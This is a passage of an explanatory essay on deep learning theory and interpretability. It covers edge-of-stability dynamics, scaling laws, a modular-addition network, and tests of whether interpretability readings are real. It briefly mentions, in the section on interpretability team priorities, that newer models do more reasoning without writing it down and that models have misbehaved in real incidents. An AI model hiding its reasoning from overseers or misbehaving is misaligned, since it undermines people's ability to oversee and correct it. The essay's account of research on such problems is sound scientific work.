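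Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, turned this into equations by keeping one more term in the approximation of the loss than theorists usually did. Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. At each step, approximately,

x becomes −(1 + ηy)x

y becomes y + η(α − βx²/2).

Here α is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β (not the momentum fraction) measures how steeply the sharpness varies from place to place. In the example above, a sharpness of 250 makes y equal to 50, and the first equation again gives the factor −1.5. While y is positive, the swings grow. Once x² is larger than 2α/β, the second equation makes the sharpness fall. When the sharpness drops below the limit, the swings shrink until it starts to rise again. After a change of variables, these are the equations ecologists use to model the numbers of predators and prey.

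The theory also made new predictions. It implies that gradient descent follows nearly the path it would take if someone had ordered it to reduce the loss without letting the sharpness exceed 2/η. Damian and colleagues confirmed this on standard networks. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, then averaged out the swings altogether. In the simplest case, the average path follows

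dw/dt = −(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings and takes whatever value keeps S at 2/η. They derived such equations by informal reasoning, but the equations predict the smoothed loss curves of practical networks very accurately, including for some more elaborate training methods.

In the terms used for the older cases, this one is regularity-first, and the theory came soon after the formula. The reason is probably the same as for Planck's radiation law. Theorists already had most of the argument, including the number 2/η, and the measurements showed them which step was missing.

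### Why it rises at all

The theory of the edge of stability assumes progressive sharpening. Damian and colleagues explicitly assume that α, the rate of progressive sharpening, is positive, and Cohen, Damian and colleagues say that the rise in sharpness "remains theoretically unexplained".

Mathematicians have proved that the curvature of the loss rises during training in some simple cases. Simon and colleagues cite proofs for deep linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear function between layers. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves it for a tiny network with suitable starting weights. Training moves some of that network's examples closer to the border between two classes, where the loss curves most. Nobody knows whether a similar process explains the rise in large networks.

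The rise in sharpness is also less universal than the first experiments suggested. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) reviews reports that it is weak in shallow networks and with small datasets. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026), where the networks trained on inputs altered to fool them, sharpness rose at first and then drifted down.

In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained the same networks with ten optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes in the weights, to separate the causes of the rise in sharpness. They used a wide range of learning rates. Once they adjusted for each optimizer's overall strength, the sharpness followed almost the same curve for all of them until it neared the edge of stability. The curve differed between types of network. So the rise seems to come from the network and its task, and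 the optimizer determines only where it stops. They also report that at low learning rates the sharpness ended below its starting value. But every run lasted 200,000 steps, and a run with smaller steps doesn't get as far, so some of those runs may have ended before the rise began.

When each step uses a small random batch of the data, as in most practical training, the sharpness does not settle at 2/η, though the learning rate and batch size clearly affect it. Larger models show signs of similar behaviour. *Taming Curvature* (2026) tracked a language model with a billion weights and found that its curvature, adjusted for the optimizer, settled into a narrow band.

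It is also unclear how much sharpness matters for the finished network. In many networks, doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next changes the sharpness but not the outputs. Rescaling of this kind can therefore make a good network arbitrarily sharp. The theory of sharpness explains some of what happens during training, but it does not explain what a network has learned.

### Scaling laws

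The best-known regularity in the field doesn't require looking inside a network. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss on new text falls as a power of its size, as long as it has enough data and training:

L = (N₀/N)^a,

where N is the number of weights, and N₀ and a are constants. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and of computing. Kaplan's value for a was about 0.076. Doubling the number of weights then multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, and ten times as many weights multiply it by 0.84. Companies use such laws to decide how large a model to train before they spend the money.

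No theory yet reliably predicts the exponents for realistic networks from facts known in advance, though some recent work comes closer. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations. One ties the exponent to the number of independent ways in which the data vary. Others are based on superposition or on power laws already present in the task.

Like Balmer's formula, the scaling laws are simple and were discovered before anyone could explain them. But Rydberg's constant hardly varied between elements, whereas the scaling exponents depend on the data and perhaps on the network and optimizer too, so they may have no single explanation. Better measurements of the loss probably won't explain the exponents, because the missing facts seem to be about the structure of language and images.

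### A network that adds on a clock

Interpretability tools have also produced findings for theorists to explain. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network that had learned addition modulo 113. This works like addition on a clock, where 8 o'clock plus 7 hours is 3 o'clock, but with 113 hours instead of 12. The network was trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. It first memorised those and failed on the rest, but much later it got almost all the sums right.

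Nanda and colleagues found that its weights and activations were full of waves. The network turned each number a into cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), where ω is a whole number k times 2π/113. This places the number on a circle. It then combined two numbers with a rule from school trigonometry,

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb,

and a similar one for sines. Finally, it gave each possible answer c a score based on cos ω(a + b − c), which is largest when c is the right answer.

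A single wave does not clearly separate the right answer from all the wrong ones. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. With k = 35, that answer scores −0.37, but some other wrong answers score well. The network used a handful of values of k, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them. When the researchers removed the parts of the calculation that used these waves, the network failed, but removing the other parts did no harm.

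Nobody had designed the network to do this, and the discovery led theorists to ask why training produces waves in such tasks. Simon and colleagues cite several papers that have since derived the waves mathematically. They describe a similar history for induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. In both cases the instrument came first, and its findings were precise enough for theorists to work with. It helped a great deal that modular addition has a known mathematical structure, which tasks such as recognising irony lack.

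### The biology and the physics of networks

Simon and colleagues think results like these are the beginnings of a science they call learning mechanics. It would describe how training changes a network in terms of averages and totals, such as the loss and the sharpness, and make numerical predictions about them. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and interpretability, which catalogues particular mechanisms, to biology. The study of a model's capabilities, goals and personality would then be a kind of psychology.

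Part of this theory already has a practical use. The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to scale the starting weights and learning rates with width so that a network would still learn new features even at infinite width. With their method, the best learning rate stays nearly constant as width changes, so engineers can find it on a small network and use it on a large one. This resembles matching the Reynolds number in a wind tunnel, where the theory also came before the practical method. But the theory of infinitely wide networks doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

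Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will also give interpretability firmer foundations. Interpretability researchers usually assume that features are directions, that few are active at once, and that each mechanism occupies a limited part of the network. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. It might also supply a definition of a feature, which the field still lacks. Interpretability tools can be useful without that definition, just as thermometers were useful long before anyone could define temperature.

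Simon and colleagues mention steam engines, which prompted thermodynamics, as a precedent. The comparison only partly supports them, because Carnot took his problem from the engines but did not get his theory from the indicator, the instrument that measured the pressure inside them.

The search for one correct set of features may be a mistake. A larger sparse autoencoder finds more and finer features, which many people treat as a defect. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reply in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the true one. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports prediction, intervention and an understanding of causes. Steel supports their view, since grains, crystal lattices and dislocations are all real and each explains something different. But people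 eventually worked out how the levels in steel fit together, which has not yet happened for neural networks.

### Useful tools first

Some of the largest interpretability teams have turned away from full explanation. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring progress by experiment. Nanda's work on modular addition is one of the best examples of ambitious reverse-engineering.

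Anthropic's team has made a similar change, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to aim at fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of what it is doing. Another is that models have misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators want to know why.

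The team is still developing its tools. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes sparse autoencoders as valuable and presents a new variant. Work with a practical aim can also lead to theory. Boulton and Watt wanted the indicator for adjusting valves, and Guinier was not trying to explain age hardening when he found the copper flakes. The more likely problem is that a team looking for warning signs will stop once it finds one that works, and leave others to explain why it works.

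### Doubts about a compact theory

Much in Nguyen's survey supports the sceptics. Deep learning has regularities, such as better performance with more computing, but they typically hold only in closely related settings. The law of gravity, by contrast, applies to both a falling stone and the moon's orbit. Most successful results in the field come from trial and error, and few confirm a prediction made beforehand.

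The size of the task is another reason for doubt. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. It is unclear how to measure this percentage, but few in the field would claim it is large.

A more basic objection is that a network that does a task well may have no short description if the task itself has none. Simon and colleagues themselves point out that nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats in a photograph, which is why people use neural networks for the job. If the objection is right, the success with modular addition would be misleading, because that task has a short answer that a network could find.

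This seems a strong argument against a compact theory of everything a large network has learned, but it is much weaker against a compact theory of training. The gas laws leave out the paths of individual molecules, and the equations for the edge of stability similarly hold whether a network is learning to recognise dogs or ships. Simon and colleagues also point to evidence that networks with different designs and data often develop similar internal representations, which would be odd if each network were complicated in its own unrelated way. But their apparent similarity depends heavily on the measure used, and researchers have not agreed on one.

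## Testing whether interpretability readings are real

Interpretability tools can help explain what a network has learned only if their readings are accurate. Several also show meaningful-looking structure in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after the dead fish in the brain scanner, describes a simple test on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with its weights replaced by random numbers. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and looked for patterns that went with favourable or unfavourable reviews. Some patterns passed the usual 5 percent threshold, but the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests and did not expect these weak correlations to survive a correction. A probe also predicted better than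 chance whether sentences it had not seen were favourable or unfavourable, probably because even a random network gives different words different activations, so the probe can learn from labelled sentences which words go with praise.

### Features and algorithms in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on models from Pythia, a family of open language models, and on versions of the same models with random weights. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that no word looked the same twice. Another language model then described 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, and each feature was scored on how well that model could use the description to tell where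 the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance.

Most features in the random networks responded to a single token, which is a word or part of a word. One responded to "Stark" in Tony Stark, Starkville and Stark Raving Solutions, but its description wrongly said that it picked out people or things with authority over something. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. This difference is probably the best sign in these results that training had an effect, but the scores did not reflect it.

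Tests that change the activations can go wrong too. To test whether a network implements a certain algorithm, a researcher looks for a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, such that changing a variable has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching activations. Researchers usually allow only linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, without a limit of this kind any algorithm can be matched to any network that solves the task.

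The proof relies especially on two of these assumptions. The first is that no two inputs give a layer the same activations. The activations then identify the input, so a flexible enough map can work like a lookup table that assigns each variable whatever value the algorithm requires. The second is that, for every possible answer, some setting of the layer produces it. The map can then turn a changed variable back into activations that give the required answer.

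Sutter and colleagues tried this on sentences such as one where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm used the order of the names. With a flexible map, it matched randomly initialized Pythia models of every size they tried with 100 percent accuracy, though none of these models could do the task. But the map failed when the test sentences contained names it had not been trained on. Linear maps were less prone to false matches, and their accuracy more closely followed the model's own progress in training. This seems a good reason to prefer them, though Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot formally justify the preference, and some networks may store information nonlinearly.

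### One small network, thousands of explanations

A network that has learned its task can still have too many explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways, which makes about 45,500 explanations in all.

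They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms fitted, with 159 perfect matches in total. In further experiments, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one reading.

This is a failure of identifiability because the available observations fit more than one candidate explanation. X-ray crystallographers had the same problem, but they could usually rule out wrong structures using facts about chemistry and density. Interpretability researchers have few such outside facts.

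### Four ways to be wrong

The salmon paper distinguishes four types of failure, which need different remedies.

Estimation error means a result depends on the particular sample, the random starting point or the number of tests, as with the uncorrected correlations in random BERT. More data and standard statistics can deal with this kind of error.

Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the kind being considered fits badly. For instance, the network that learned to add on a clock places numbers on circles. A researcher who looked for a single direction along which the numbers increase steadily from 0 to 112 would get large errors no matter how much data she collected.

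Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit the data equally well, as with XOR. More data of the same kind does not help, because the explanations make the same predictions about it.

The last type is a mismatch between what someone measures and what they claim. A probe's accuracy shows that activations contain information about whether a review is favourable. A researcher who reports this as evidence that the network works out the reviewer's opinion may be drawing a wrong conclusion from a correct measurement.

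### Why redundant pathways pass a causal test

Interventions can mislead as well as probes, as a small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows. Let the input X be 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, both copy it, and the output is

Y = A or B.

The usual test of a circuit sets everything outside it to zero and checks whether the output stays the same. If the circuit contains only A, then B becomes 0 and Y = A = X, which is correct. A circuit with only B also passes, and so does one with both. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both neurons, but no rule that treats A and B alike can choose between them. A researcher who instead removed one neuron at a time might conclude that neither matters, because the other still produces the correct output.

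A better intervention is to force A to 1 while X is 0. The real network then outputs 1, but the explanation that contains only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both neurons remains. These interventions were easy to find because the network has two neurons and we knew how it worked. Language models also contain parts that compensate for each other, sometimes only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate their effects.

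### A checking procedure

No single check catches all of these errors, but a researcher can combine several:

1. Run the same analysis on a network with random weights, and see how much better the trained network scores.
2. Change the activations that supposedly matter, and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.
3. Test the explanation on inputs that played no part in finding it, as Sutter and colleagues did with new names.
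4. Compare the result with that of a method that would not make the same mistakes.
5. Plant a known mechanism in a network, and see whether the tool recovers it.

A random network is a null model, and comparing a trained network with many of them takes little mathematics. If m out of B random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the probability of such a result by chance is about

p = (1 + m)/(1 + B).

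Even 20 random networks are enough to get below 5 percent, since 1/21 is 0.048.

The salmon paper applied this test with 100 random networks for each probe. On film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. On parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about opinions, because averaging over a whole sentence may be a poor way to look for it.

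The test partly confirmed an earlier published finding that a probe can read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations, which had suggested that the model had a kind of map. In a Pythia model with 160 million weights, the probe explained about 45 percent of the variation in location using only the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words before the first layer processes them. With random layers on top of the trained embeddings, this fell to about 38 percent by the last layer. The figure was clearly higher after the trained layers, so they had added some geographic information, but less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

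### Circuits under test

Automated methods for finding circuits have had mixed results. They usually evaluate a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how little the network's output changes when researchers replace the signals from everything outside the circuit. But replacing those signals also changes the inputs to the circuit itself, much as osmium changed the bacteria that microscopists used it to preserve.

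Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of same-size circuits produced by four automated methods on four language tasks. They measured each circuit's faithfulness and how often it gave the full model's answer on new prompts. In 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with higher faithfulness gave the full model's answer less often.

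How often faithfulness ranked circuits wrongly depended heavily on the choice of replacement signals. For a task that involved completing a span of years with a later year, Geng and colleagues compared circuits they had made by editing a published one. Faithfulness ranked 4.4 percent of pairs wrongly when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and 53.4 percent when they were zeros. The researchers then selected 100 cases in which the wrong ranking persisted, and restoring some of the original signals reversed the ranking in 96 of them. This is good evidence that the replacement itself partly caused the wrong rankings. However, the researchers also replaced outside signals when they measured how often a circuit gave the right answer, so the same problem affects their standard of comparison.

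Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two automated methods for finding circuits on five models and six tasks. The circuits they found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, meaning that 23 percent of the components found by either method were found by both. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 components each would share about 37. Circuits that one method found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. The disagreement is more troubling because the two methods use similar formulas and should agree more than unrelated methods would.

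On most tasks, removing the task's circuit hurt the model's performance more than removing a random set of components of the same size and type. But removing the circuit for a different task usually hurt performance nearly as much, which suggests that many of the components are necessary for almost every task. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but varied a lot from one example to the next.

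### Planted mechanisms

Researchers can plant a known mechanism in a network using Tracr, which converts a short computer program into network weights. However, the resulting weights are unnatural. InterpBench is a collection of networks trained to keep the same circuits but with weights more like those of ordinary networks. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses 84 of these circuits, with 163 labelled components, to test whether AI agents can work out what each component does.

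Geng and colleagues also used InterpBench. On one task, when they replaced signals with zeros, the faithfulness score ranked the planted circuit and an altered one in the wrong order in 71.7 percent of comparisons. The circuit with the higher score was on average 61 percentage points worse at reproducing the model's answers. When they used signals from other prompts as replacements, the error rate was 1.1 percent, so this test helps researchers choose which version of the method to use.

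Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether sparse autoencoders could recover features that were known in advance. They made artificial 100-dimensional activations, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions, which served as the features. As in real data, some features were much more common than others. Four types of sparse autoencoder all reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

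This test was demanding because, with 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the interference is about √(20/100), or 45 percent of a feature's own strength. TopK still recovered 99.9 percent of the features when all were equally common, so the test was not impossible. Researchers who looked only at how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations would have had no reason to choose TopK.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some parts at or near random values. These restricted autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones on standard measures. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well descriptions fitted the features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. The comparison is a little unfair to ordinary autoencoders, because the restricted ones could still learn. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least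 0.8 with its random starting point. That leaves room for a learned component of up to 0.6 of its length, which is large given that two random directions in that model typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. The results show that the standard measures are weak tests, but not that the ordinary autoencoders learned nothing.

### What the defenders can say

A random network differs from the dead salmon because its activations depend on every word it receives, while the fish's brain carried no information about the photographs. Language is already sparse, since any particular word is usually absent, and Heap and colleagues show with small artificial examples that random layers can preserve or even strengthen this sparse structure. A sparse autoencoder that finds a feature for "Stark" in a random network may therefore be describing that network correctly, but it would be a mistake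 to credit the feature to training.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Physics has a precedent in the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same motions. However, this argument works only for questions on which the rival explanations agree. In the network with neurons A and B, either neuron alone correctly predicts the output for every ordinary input. But if an engineer relied on the explanation containing only A and deleted A to stop the output, the output would continue unchanged.

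Interpretability researchers can also make exact null models easily, which no earlier science could do. Nanninga could leave out the fixative, but he could not make a bacterium identical to his own except for one structure. Researchers studying a network can randomize only one layer, rotate the activations at random, or use a copy saved halfway through training. Some of these checks take no more computing than running the network once. The choice of check matters because each tests something different. If Heap and colleagues had compared trained models only with their noise control, the autoencoders would have passed easily.

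### From small networks to large ones

Most of the clearest results come from small networks, and it is uncertain how many of them hold for large ones. In aerodynamics, equations showed which number a scale model and a full-size aircraft must share for results from the model to apply to the aircraft. Nobody has found such a number for comparing circuits in small and large networks.

A check that works on a small network may not work on a larger one. An earlier study of a one-layer network found that description scores clearly separated trained from random versions. Heap and colleagues also found fairly low scores for random versions of their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in wider networks, but fewer when they trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, up to about four. Large language models are wider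 than the XOR network and compute more things at once, so these results don't show which effect would be stronger in them. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) reports that a model's design predicts the shape of its circuits better than its size does. The important difference was whether the model's attention heads, the parts that move information between words, share some of their calculations. Circuits were concentrated in one or two heads on all three tasks when they did, but spread over tens to hundreds of heads when the heads worked separately. In the models with separate heads, the most important heads also changed between easy and hard inputs. If this holds generally, a small model with the same kind of attention as a large one may be a better guide to it than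 a bigger model with a different kind.

There is also direct evidence that some findings carry over between models. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes a method that uses circuits from a smaller model to predict circuits in a larger one. Across two families of models and six tasks, the predicted circuits were often faithful, and sometimes more so than circuits found by analysing the larger model directly. This is encouraging, but faithfulness is the same kind of score that Geng and colleagues found could favour the worse circuit. The evidence would be more convincing if the smaller model's circuit also predicted the effects of changing particular activations in the larger model.
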